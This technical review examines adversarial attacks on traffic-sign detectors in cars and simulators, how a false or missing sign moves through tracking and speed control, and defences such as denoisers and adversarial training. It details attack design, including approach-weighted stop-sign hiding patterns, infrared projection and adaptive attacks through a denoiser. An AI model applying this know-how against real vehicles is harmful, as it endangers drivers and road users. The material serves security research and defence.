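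Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they counted all the sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four.

### Cars that remember signs

Part of the explanation may be what a car does after detecting a sign. Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, because they kept its type and position in memory until they had passed it. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds.

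Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a real system would follow the majority of its predictions, so hiding a sign in most frames would be enough. If the system has sign memory, a single clear view of the sign can defeat the attack. The same memory helps an attacker who uses false signs, because detecting the false sign once can be enough.

Wang and colleagues put this into a formula. They divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack's success rate in stretch $j$ is $f_j$, then

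$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{false sign} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{v\,t},$$

where $d$ is the distance from which the detector can normally find the sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time it needs to memorise a sign. With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and a false sign 97%.

They then measured the three hiding attacks on the models for which each was computed, and applied the formula:

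| Attack | Average success per frame | Modelled success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The average can obscure distances at which an attack rarely works. Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid the sign in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, where the sign would be clearly visible to the car. For Zhao and colleagues' attack, the formula gives 45.1% for hiding a sign on the original model and 12.4% on unknown models. For the version that creates false signs, it gives 87.6% and 64.2%.

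The formula treats the stretches as independent, but a pattern that hides the sign at one moment will often still hide it a moment later, because the view has hardly changed. The formula therefore probably overstates how hard it is to hide a sign and how easy it is to create a false one. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the cars, so the figures for false signs are predictions.

Memory can't be the main reason for all the failures either. The car without memory resisted all six hiding attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember stop signs. Poor transfer to an unfamiliar model more likely explains the failures on the car without memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

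It is also unclear what happens when the label changes as the car approaches the sign. An attack that turns "50" into "80" has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones.

### Infrared light

A perturbation can reach a car's camera without being visible to people, because many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues project a pattern of coarse squares onto a sign using this light. They chose the pattern with expectation over transformation, simulating changes in angle, distance, brightness, alignment and motion blur. The search needs only the model's output scores, not its gradients.

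They tested ten patterns for each aim. The stationary columns below give the share of patterns that worked, and the moving ones the share of video frames:

| Aim | Indoors | Outdoors | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Read a speed limit as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Read a stop sign as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
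| Read a sign as any other sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide a sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first four rows are for a classifier that names signs already cut out of the image, and the last is for a detector. In simulation, patterns computed to hide signs from YOLOv8 also hid them from Faster R-CNN in 94% of cases, and patterns computed for Faster R-CNN worked on YOLOv8 about as often. Patterns meant to make one classifier give any wrong label also worked on other classifiers in 56% to 77% of cases.

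The hiding result is less impressive if the car remembers signs, because at 30 km/h the detector still found the sign in one frame out of seven. Wang and colleagues showed that one second is long enough for a car to memorise a sign. They didn't test shorter times, so it is unclear whether scattered single frames would be enough.

Daylight is a bigger obstacle. Zimmer and colleagues ran their stationary tests at about 1,000 lux, the brightness of a well-lit room or a dull day. In their simulations, the success rate for getting German speed-limit signs misread as the lowest limit fell from 96% at 10 lux to 5% at 5,000 lux. Hiding a sign from YOLOv8 was less sensitive to brightness and still worked in 85% of cases at 5,000 lux. Wang and colleagues tested their cars in sunshine at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, much brighter than any condition in the infrared study.

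The attack also requires a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many carmakers leave the filter out because it adds cost and makes the camera less sensitive in the dark. They used their own cameras and openly available models, and did not test the sign recognition of any production car.

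## What a false or missing sign does to the vehicle

A detection error affects how the car drives only if the rest of the car's software, or its driver, acts on it. A tracker, a digital map and a speed controller may all come between the detector and the brakes, and each can filter out the error or pass it on.

### From a false box to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway with that limit, and an attack makes its detector report a "speed limit 30" sign that doesn't exist. The false sign may go through four stages:

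1. **Detection.** The box passes the confidence threshold and NMS in one camera image.
2. **Tracking.** The tracker accepts an object only after a set number of detections in a row, and drops it only after a set number of misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list settings of 4 detections and 6 misses for Baidu's Apollo driving software, and 3 and 5 for Autoware.AI. At 20 images per second, four detections take 0.2 seconds, during which the car covers 7 metres.
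3. **Comparison with the map.** The car may check the sign against the speed limit stored for that road.
4. **Speed control.** A controller brakes or accelerates toward the accepted limit.

The simulated car of AbdElSalam and colleagues shows the shortest version of this path. YOLOX reads the signs, and a proportional-integral controller sets the brake and throttle from the difference between the detected limit and the current speed. In its textbook form, such a controller calculates

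$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad e = v_{\text{limit}} - v,$$

where $K_p$ and $K_i$ are fixed weights, a positive $u$ means throttle and a negative $u$ means brake. When the detector reports the false "30", $e$ jumps from 0 to −90 km/h and the car brakes. AbdElSalam and colleagues describe no map or plausibility check that would prevent this. They showed the car reading genuine 40 and 60 km/h signs and did not attack it.

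They built the simulation for FOCETA, a European research project that also checked a car of this design against formal safety rules. One rule requires the car to identify every sign correctly and never exceed the current limit. Another requires that, for a set time after the car detects a new limit, its speed not exceed that limit by more than a set percentage. Even without an attack, the car broke the rules when a new sign lowered the limit and when its speed oscillated around a new limit. Because the second rule uses the detected limit, it applies to a false "30" exactly as it does to a real one. Checking the first rule would reveal the error, but only where the true sign is known, as in a simulator.

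### Braking from 120 to 30

How hard the car brakes depends on the system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance, which warns a speeding driver or slows the car. A system that slows the car may decelerate by at most 3 m/s². At that rate, going from 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) to 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) takes

$$t = \frac{33.3 - 8.3}{3} \approx 8.3 \text{ s}, \qquad d = \frac{33.3^2 - 8.3^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 174 \text{ m}.$$

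The car loses about 11 km/h for every second that it acts on the false sign. If the tracker drops the sign after half a second, the car slows by only 5 km/h. If the system stores detected signs, as some production cars do, the car can slow to 30 km/h.

The main danger is being hit from behind. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but starts 1.5 seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed difference times the delay, 25 m/s × 1.5 s = 37.5 metres. At 120 km/h, a two-second gap is 67 metres, so 29 metres remain. A one-second gap is only 33 metres, so the cars collide unless the second driver brakes harder. On an empty motorway, the same false sign adds a few seconds to the journey.

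A car can't reject a "30" on a motorway just because its map makes the sign look suspicious. The map may be missing some signs, such as temporary ones at roadworks, and the European Commission designed one of its approval tests to make sure that cars recognise them. An attacker could also choose a more believable limit, such as 80 km/h. Braking to that speed from 120 km/h at the same rate still takes 3.7 seconds and 103 metres.

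### Missing signs and contradictory signs

When the detector misses a new speed-limit sign, the car keeps using the old limit. Nothing alerts the driver, and the car may enter a village at the speed allowed on the road outside it.

Missing a stop sign or detecting it late has more immediate consequences. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 85 km/h in CARLA. The car braked at a constant rate once it detected the sign with enough confidence. It stopped about 4 metres before an ordinary sign, but about 10 metres past one whose surface they had edited to imitate a published attack. Under constant braking, each metre of delay in detection moves the stopping point one metre further, so the detector must have recognised the altered sign about 15 metres, or 0.6 seconds,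 late. When they matched the braking force to the remaining distance, the car stopped in time even with the altered sign.

The effect of many false signs at once is harder to trace through the system. The iterative attack on the YOLOX speed-sign detector produced about 28 boxes for every original one on real images. If the boxes show different speed limits, the car's response depends on how it chooses among them. A car that follows the lowest limit would slow down drastically, while one that follows the newest might alternate between braking and accelerating.

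A plausibility check could reject any image with many contradictory speed limits, though it would need some tolerance because real roads can have different limits for different lanes or for lorries. But rejecting the image also discards any genuine sign in it, so the car keeps its previous limit, as if the attack had hidden the sign. A tracker would remove many of the remaining false boxes if they appear in different places from one image to the next. One steady, believable sign is therefore more useful than dozens of contradictory ones to an attacker who wants the car to brake.

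### Stop-sign attacks that did not affect the car

Wang and colleagues measured how much a detector's errors affect what the vehicle does. They tested five combinations of attack and detector, using three printed stop-sign attacks that a later study also tried on production cars, and the detectors YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. None of these attacks is FGSM, but the software that runs after the detector handles a missed sign the same way whatever caused it.

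They filmed the printed signs on a real road from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them in every 5-metre stretch. Then they drove a simulated car toward a stop sign and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the measured rates. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, Apollo's route planner and OpenPilot's speed controller. They ran each combination ten times at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

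The attacks hid the sign in 45% of images on average, ranging from 5% to 71% depending on the combination. But whenever the car obeyed the ordinary sign at a given speed, it also obeyed the altered one.

This result follows from the car's stopping distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. YOLOv3 still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of images at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had accepted the sign before the car had to brake. With a miss rate of 9.6%, six misses in a row would happen less than once in a million attempts.

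The highest success rate, 71% for YOLOv2, is also misleading because it is an average over distances from 4 to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres the detector never found the ordinary stop sign either. At 10 to 15 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often (76%) than the ordinary one (71%).

The simulation may overstate the car's safety because, like the formula for sign memory, it treats misses as independent. If misses were clustered, the tracker would drop a sign more often at the same average miss rate.

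### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's approach. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with a width of $s = Lf/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If a car starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at a constant speed $v$ with $\eta$ images per second, the number of images taken before the sign reaches width $s$ is

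$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\Big(D_0 - \frac{Lf}{s}\Big), \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}.$$

The sign therefore appears small in most images. The earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally when computing their patterns, which gave too much weight to close views. The new version samples each size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$. It also excludes distances at which the car is too close to stop or too far away to detect the sign.

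Against YOLOv5, the share of images with a missed sign rose from 41% to 62%. At 35 mph, the car ran none of ten stop signs under the original attack and all ten under the new one. It ran eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph, when the car needs less distance to stop, it ran only one, and only after a further change to the pattern.

The effect of the attack also depended on how hard the car braked. In another test at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in half the runs when the car used Autoware.AI's tracking settings and braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it braked at 6.0 m/s² with the same tracker. The car needs about 36 metres to stop at the lower braking rate and about 20 metres at the higher one. YOLOv5 detected the altered sign in 88% of images at 20 to 25 metres but in only 4% at 30 to 35 metres, so at the lower rate the car had to start braking before YOLOv5 could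 reliably detect the sign.

### Why false signs pass the tracker more easily

The tracker's rules, like sign memory, make it easier to create a false sign than to delete a real one. Suppose an attack works in 60% of images, independently of one another, and the camera takes 20 images per second. With Apollo's settings, four false detections in a row create a sign, and the chance of this happening within one second is 72%. Six misses in a row delete a real sign, and the chance of that is 29%. Another setting that Wang and colleagues tested deletes a sign only after 40 misses, which takes at least two seconds.

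Ma and colleagues tested false stop signs on a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. They used an image generator to make pictures that detectors recognise as stop signs but most people do not. The car stopped for their picture in all ten runs but never for three earlier designs. They attribute the difference to how far away the detector can recognise each design. In outdoor tests, YOLOv3 recognised their picture from up to 30 metres away, but one of the earlier designs only from about 15.

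Ma and colleagues also drove two production cars past false signs for "5 km/h" or "children crossing". The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes. The researchers watched the displays but did not measure the cars' speed, so this part of the test shows that the signs deceived the recognition system but not that a car would have braked for them.

A false sign can slow a car even when the detector's test scores hardly change. At 20 images per second, four images with a false sign are 0.006% of an hour's driving, so precision measured over the hour would barely fall. But if the four come in a row, Apollo's tracker will accept the sign. With the stop signs, however, the detector missed the sign in many images and the car still stopped. In both cases, the timing of the errors mattered more than their average rate. Timing also matters for the distance errors in OpenPilot's model, which were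 largest when the car ahead was close.

### Driving with perturbed camera images

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, altered the whole camera image instead of a printed sign while a simulated car drove. An attacker with access to the camera feed could do the same. They tested two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic in CARLA. Both systems compute driving commands directly from sensor data instead of passing a list of detected signs to a separate controller.

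One of the attacks adds "ghost objects" to the image to flood detectors with false detections, while keeping every pixel change within ε = 4 or ε = 8. It uses neither FGSM nor PGD, and it was prepared without access to the two driving systems. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light:

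| Driving system | ε | No attack | Every image | Every 4th image | Every 11th image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 4 | 100 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Transfuser | 8 | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Interfuser | 4 | 74.2 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Interfuser | 8 | 74.2 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Altering only every 11th image, about two per second, reduced Transfuser's score to 60, which corresponds to one collision with another vehicle. Small perturbations can therefore make a simulated car crash even when its other sensors still work.

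The individual numbers are much less reliable. At ε = 4, altering every fourth image did far more damage to Transfuser than altering every image. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the perturbation falls on an important part of the scene at a critical moment. Chance is another likely reason, since the scores appear to come from single runs. Interfuser completed the route more often under attack than without one, because it drove so cautiously on the clean run that it ran out of time. Interfuser also got a perfect score in three of nine tests with simulated electromagnetic interference. Several runs per setting would show how much of the variation comes from the traffic.

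A low driving score does not always mean dangerous driving either. Under the strongest continuous interference, Transfuser scored 0.26 with no recorded violations, because it covered only 3 metres of the route.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel used FGSM and PGD in a study with a real robot car, which sends its camera images to a server for detection. But they measured the two attacks only by the detector's precision and recall. Their driving results come from a separate attack on the car's network connection. On a track with three stop signs, the car stopped at all three when they delayed its messages by 100 milliseconds and at none when the delay was 150 or 250 milliseconds. When they dropped 2% or 5% of the data packets, it stopped only at the first sign.

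These results show that the robot's driving depends on messages arriving promptly, but they do not show how it would drive under FGSM. They are also relevant to attacks that slow a detector or tracker with false boxes, though at ε = 8 the delay measured on an embedded computer was mostly too short to matter.

None of these experiments applies FGSM to a sign detector and then measures the car's speed. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform built on CARLA, could support such a test because it includes FGSM and PGD among its 23 digital attacks and can run them while a car is driving. A useful test would repeat each drive many times, with and without the perturbation, and record the detected speed limit, the tracked limit and the car's speed.

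### Cars on the road today

In the European Union, intelligent speed assistance has been compulsory in new vehicle types since July 2022 and in all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. It may use a camera, map data or both. The manufacturer can choose between a system that warns the driver and one that limits the speed, so a false "30" has different effects in different cars:

| System | What happens at 120 km/h after a false "30" |
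|---|---|
| Warning by light and sound | The light flashes within 1.5 seconds, and a sound follows after 3 seconds and lasts at most 5 |
| Speed control | The car starts to slow within 1.5 seconds, by at most 3 m/s² |

The driver can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch the whole system off until the next start. A false sign can also affect the car's speed through cruise control. If cruise control is active in a car that otherwise only warns, the system must either try to reduce the speed or alert the driver. The rule allows speed assistance to switch itself off while an automated driving system controls the speed, so the rule does not determine how a self-driving car responds to signs.

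An attentive driver can therefore correct most errors, but a driverless car lacks that protection. The protection also weakens if frequent false warnings lead people to ignore the system or turn it off.

The rule also allows for ordinary mistakes. A system passes the road test if it shows the correct limit for 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each type of road. On a 500-kilometre journey, it could show a wrong limit for 50 kilometres without any attack and still pass. The requirement covers only undamaged, uncovered signs, so a car can pass without reading a sign with stickers on it.

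The evidence described here comes from simulators, a model road and controlled drives past test signs, and includes no road accident traced to an adversarial perturbation. However, recognition errors have had serious consequences even without an attacker. Al Islam and El-Wakeel point to the fatal 2018 collision in Arizona between an Uber test vehicle and a pedestrian. The vehicle failed to identify the pedestrian's bicycle consistently before the impact.

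An investigator would find it hard to distinguish a digital attack from an ordinary error. Unlike a printed sign, which leaves physical evidence, the perturbation exists only in the image data and may be impossible to find without the original camera images.

### What the cybersecurity rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity conditions for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must:

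- run a certified system for managing cyber risks during development, production and the years afterwards
- assess the risks to the vehicle type, including a list of known threats and any other relevant risk
- protect the vehicle against those risks and test the protection before approval
- detect attacks on vehicles in use and keep data that allow an analysis afterwards
- report to the authorities at least once a year.

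The authority must also test a vehicle itself or together with the manufacturer, and must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete.

The regulation's list of threats covers one way of delivering adversarial perturbations, although it doesn't mention them or neural networks. The list includes unauthorised hardware that intercepts data inside the vehicle, which describes the device that Wu and colleagues placed between a camera and a computer. For this threat, the regulation requires measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Elsewhere it suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. Checking a detected speed limit against a map would be one example.

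It is less clear whether the regulation covers printed signs and projected light. The list includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A false sign in front of a camera arguably fits that description, but UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a printed sign does not alter any of those components. A manufacturer must show that it considered the relevant risks and tested its protections, but the regulation sets no minimum for a detector's performance under attack, such as a particular precision or recall on images altered with FGSM.

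## Defences and how far they hold

A defence can clean the image before the detector receives it, train the detector on attacked images, or compare the detector's output with that of other detectors or with earlier images. Most defences recover much of the lost accuracy when the attacker doesn't know about them. An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, is a much harder test. Researchers have run such attacks on adversarially trained detectors and on a recent system that generates new detectors for every image. Tests of the YOLOX denoiser, and of filters and image repair on YOLOv8, included only attackers who were unaware of the defence.

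### A denoiser guided by the detector's features

A denoiser is a network that tries to undo the attack on an image. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found that training one to minimise the pixel difference between its output $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$ is not enough to protect a classifier. They placed such a denoiser in front of the classifier Inception v3 and attacked the classifier with FGSM and iterative FGSM at ε = 16. The denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel error, yet accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without it. The remaining error grew from layer to layer of the classifier until it was almost as large as under the original attack.

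They therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's internal response instead of the pixels:

$$L = \lVert f(\hat{x}) - f(x) \rVert_1,$$

where $f$ is the output of a late layer. Using the raw class scores for $f$ raised accuracy to 69.2% at ε = 16 and 75.2% at ε = 4, and cost only half a percentage point on clean images. The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser had partly learned to add changes that counteract the attack's effect on the classifier.

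Nader and colleagues adapted this method to their speed-sign detector. In place of the class scores, they compare the three feature maps from which YOLOX makes its predictions, called P3, P4 and P5. One training step runs as follows:

1. **Attack.** Alter a clean image with FGSM, with ε between 0 and 5.
2. **Cleaning.** Let the denoiser estimate the perturbation, and subtract the estimate from the image.
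3. **Comparison.** Run the clean and the cleaned image through the detector and calculate the loss from their feature maps.
4. **Update.** Adjust the denoiser's weights to lower the loss.

For a batch of $N$ images, the loss adds up the differences over the images:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{images}}\;\sum_{k=3}^{5} \lVert P_k(\hat{x}) - P_k(x) \rVert_1 + \lambda R,$$

where $R$ penalises impossible pixel and noise values and λ is its weight. With the denoiser in place, the detector gave these results:

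| Test images | Attack | Precision | Recall | Boxes per 100 original boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 0.9580 | 0.9763 | 102 |
| Real | FGSM | 0.7392 | 0.7168 | 97 |
| Real | Iterative FGSM | 0.7067 | 0.6994 | 99 |
| CARLA | None | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 100 |
| CARLA | FGSM | 0.8857 | 0.8994 | 102 |
| CARLA | Iterative FGSM | 0.1881 | 0.7695 | 409 |
| Mixed | None | 0.9874 | 0.9924 | 101 |
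| Mixed | FGSM | 0.8785 | 0.8739 | 99 |
| Mixed | Iterative FGSM | 0.8624 | 0.8609 | 100 |

On real images, the denoiser cut false boxes from about 2,800 per 100 original boxes to 29, but the detector still lost 30 of every 100 original boxes. On CARLA images, the detector still reported about four boxes for every original one after denoising, and roughly four in five were wrong.

The denoiser for the mixed images had the best results under the iterative attack, although it was the smallest of the three. Its more varied training images may have helped, but each set of images also had its own detector, so the attacks differed too.

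Nader and colleagues never trained the denoiser on iterative attacks, and they conclude that it generalises to unseen attacks. Alternatively, an iterative perturbation may fit the detector's weights so closely that almost any processing weakens it. Testing a simple blur on the same images would help distinguish these explanations.

The denoiser also slows detection. On a desktop graphics card, processing an image took 0.044 seconds without it, 0.146 seconds with the large version for real images and 0.094 seconds with the smaller version. Without the denoiser, a car travelling at 120 km/h that processes one image at a time, and whose tracker needs four detections in a row, covers about 6 metres before it accepts a sign. This distance rises to about 19 metres with the large denoiser and 12 metres with the small one.

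### An attacker who knows about the denoiser

In these tests, the attacker calculated the gradient for the detector alone. An attacker who also has the denoiser's weights can treat the denoiser $D$ and the detector $F$ as one longer network:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(D(x_t)), y)\big)\big\}.$$

A simple denoiser shows why this works. Suppose it replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the detector's gradients for them are +0.03 and −0.01, as for the first two pixels in the four-pixel example. FGSM with ε = 4 changes them by +4 and −4. The average change is zero, so the denoiser removes the attack. But if the attacker calculates the gradients through the denoiser, both are +0.01. The attacker then raises both pixels by 4, and this change survives averaging. The loss rises by 4 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.08,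 half the 0.16 rise that FGSM would cause without a denoiser.

The guided denoiser for classifiers did much worse. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the released denoiser and classifier together. At ε = 4, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 75.2% Liao and colleagues had reported. The attack also produced the chosen wrong label in 100% of attempts.

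Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were "oblivious" ones, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against such attackers is of little use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) overlooks this distinction when it credits the denoiser with better robustness to white-box attacks, which is true only of oblivious ones.

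Nader and colleagues did not test their version against an adaptive attack. Nothing in its design would prevent one, since they trained the denoiser by passing gradients back through the detector, and an attacker only has to continue those gradients through the denoiser to the pixels. How far precision and recall would fall is unknown, because the 0% result is for a classifier, not a detector.

### Gradient masking

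Some defences resist gradient attacks only because the gradient no longer shows the attacker how to do damage. This is called gradient masking, and the network behind it may be as vulnerable as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three causes and a way around each:

| Cause | Example | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable gradient | Rounding pixel values | Replaces that step with an approximation when calculating the gradient |
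| Randomness | Resizing each image at random | Averages the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long chain of calculations | Cleaning an image in many rounds | Rewrites the problem so that the gradient need not pass through the chain |

For rounding, the approximation is simple. A filter $g$ that changes the image only slightly behaves almost like no filter, so the attacker runs the image through $g$ as usual but ignores $g$ on the way back:

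$$\nabla_x F(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z F(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

Signs of gradient masking include a weak iterative attack, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and a random search that finds errors where the gradient attack finds none. Another sign is an attack that doesn't improve as ε increases, or that fails even with no limit on ε. Unmodified PGD broke the guided denoiser, so that defence did not mask its gradients.

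### Filters and diffusion repair

Chen and colleagues tried simpler ways of cleaning images for their YOLOv8 stop-sign detector. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes but keeps edges. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random.

They also tested DiffPIR, which repairs images with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. DiffPIR alternates between removing noise and pulling the result back toward the image it received. Under FGSM, the detector scored as follows:

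| Defence | mAP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.65% | 89.74% | 61.04% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 74.04% | 87.01% | 63.38% |
| Randomisation | 75.58% | 89.91% | 70.49% |
| Median blurring | 85.49% | 97.32% | 75.00% |
| Diffusion repair | 97.81% | 100.00% | 93.98% |

Median blurring reduced the number of missed signs from 39 to 25 per 100, and diffusion repair reduced it to 6. Rounding hardly helped, perhaps because it can enlarge a change as well as remove it. If a filter rounds to multiples of 16, a pixel that FGSM raises from 112 to 116 returns to 112. But a pixel raised from 118 to 122 rounds to 128, while its original value would have rounded to 112, so a change of 4 levels becomes one of 16.

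Blurring raised mAP50 only from 88.97% to 89.54% against RP2, the attack that covers the surface of the sign. Patterns that cover the surface can have large patches of similar colour, which a median filter leaves unchanged. Diffusion repair raised mAP50 to 93.74%.

The filters take about 20 milliseconds per image. DiffPIR takes one to two seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 33 to 67 metres. Chen and colleagues call this delay unacceptable.

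A filter can also harm another system that uses the same camera. In OpenPilot's distance network, randomisation reduced the average error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.04 metres for cars within 20 metres. Cars 60 to 80 metres away appeared about 8 metres too far away under the attack alone, but 21 metres too close when randomisation was added.

Chen and colleagues did not test any of these defences against an adaptive attack, which is designed to take the defence into account. The randomisation method they cite has already failed such a test on a classifier. With ε at about 8 levels, *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over random draws. Diffusion repair combines randomness with a long chain of calculations, so a careless adaptive attack could easily make it look stronger than it is.

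In *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025) cleaned pictures of single signs with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. This raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points under FGSM and 30 under PGD. They also trained an autoencoder on the classifier's internal features of clean signs and flagged an image as attacked when the rebuilding error was large. This caught 72% to 100% of attacked images, depending on ε, but also flagged about 70% of clean ones.

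The study accepts false alarms on seven out of ten genuine signs because a false alarm leads only to a cautious response, such as asking the driver to take over. But a car that responded this way so often would be hard to use, and drivers would probably start to ignore the alarms. The study does not test the defence against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights $\theta$ instead of the image. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the limit:

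$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training alternates between an inner step, which perturbs the image to maximise the current network's loss, and an outer step, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD and computes new perturbations as the weights change. Training takes longer, but the finished detector runs as fast as before.

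Zhang and Wang adapted this to the one-stage detector SSD, whose class and box losses often call for different changes to the same pixel. For each training image, they compute one FGSM step on the class loss and another on the box loss, both from a random start. They then train on whichever altered image has the higher total loss. With ε = 8, mAP changed as follows:

| Attack used in training | Clean images | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Dense Adversary Generation |
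|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Full loss | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Class or box loss, whichever is stronger | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

The trained detector keeps working under attack, but it loses a third of its mAP on clean images. If a fraction $q$ of images is under the class-loss attack, the ordinary detector averages $72.1(1-q) + 1.5q$ and the trained one $48.0(1-q) + 29.1q$. These are equal at $q = 0.47$, so the trained detector has the higher average only if nearly half of all images are under attack. The average ignores how dangerous each error is, but a carmaker using the trained detector would still have to accept many more mistakes on clean images. Zhang and Wang also list small objects among the remaining failures, and distant signs appear small in the image.

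Choi and Tian added the objectness loss, the most damaging target in their attacks on YOLOv4. Their algorithm computes one FGSM step on each of the three losses, keeps the image with the highest total loss, and trains on both that image and the clean one. They then attacked the objectness loss of each trained detector with ten PGD steps at ε = 4:

| Attack used in training | mAP on KITTI | mAP on the COCO traffic subset |
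|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43% | 22.17% |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 36.13% | 33.26% |
| Objectness loss only | 49.43% | 33.30% |
| Strongest of all three losses | 42.26% | 34.77% |

Training on objectness attacks alone, rather than with the full algorithm, gives the best result on KITTI. The ordinary detector scored 80.10% mAP on clean images, and this training recovers about two-fifths of what it lost under attack. Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box losses conflict more on KITTI, so training works better when the attacks leave them out.

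They don't report how the trained detectors perform on clean images, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. They also don't count false boxes. Training on objectness attacks should help keep background scores low, because the objectness loss covers the background, but mAP alone can't show whether it prevents large numbers of false sign detections.

Adversarial training adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass, so an attack computed on the trained weights already takes the defence into account. It has held up better in such tests than most other defences. *Obfuscated Gradients* found no sign of gradient masking in the version by Mądry and colleagues, which was still 47% accurate on small colour photographs at ε of about 8. The other defences tested on those photographs fell to between 0% and 15% accuracy.

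Denoising can also hold up better as part of adversarial training. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) places filters between a classifier's layers and trains the whole network on attacked images. On ImageNet, the network kept 55.7% accuracy under ten PGD steps, up from a previous best of 27.9%, and 42.6% under 2,000 steps. Unlike the guided denoiser, these filters were trained on attacks computed through them.

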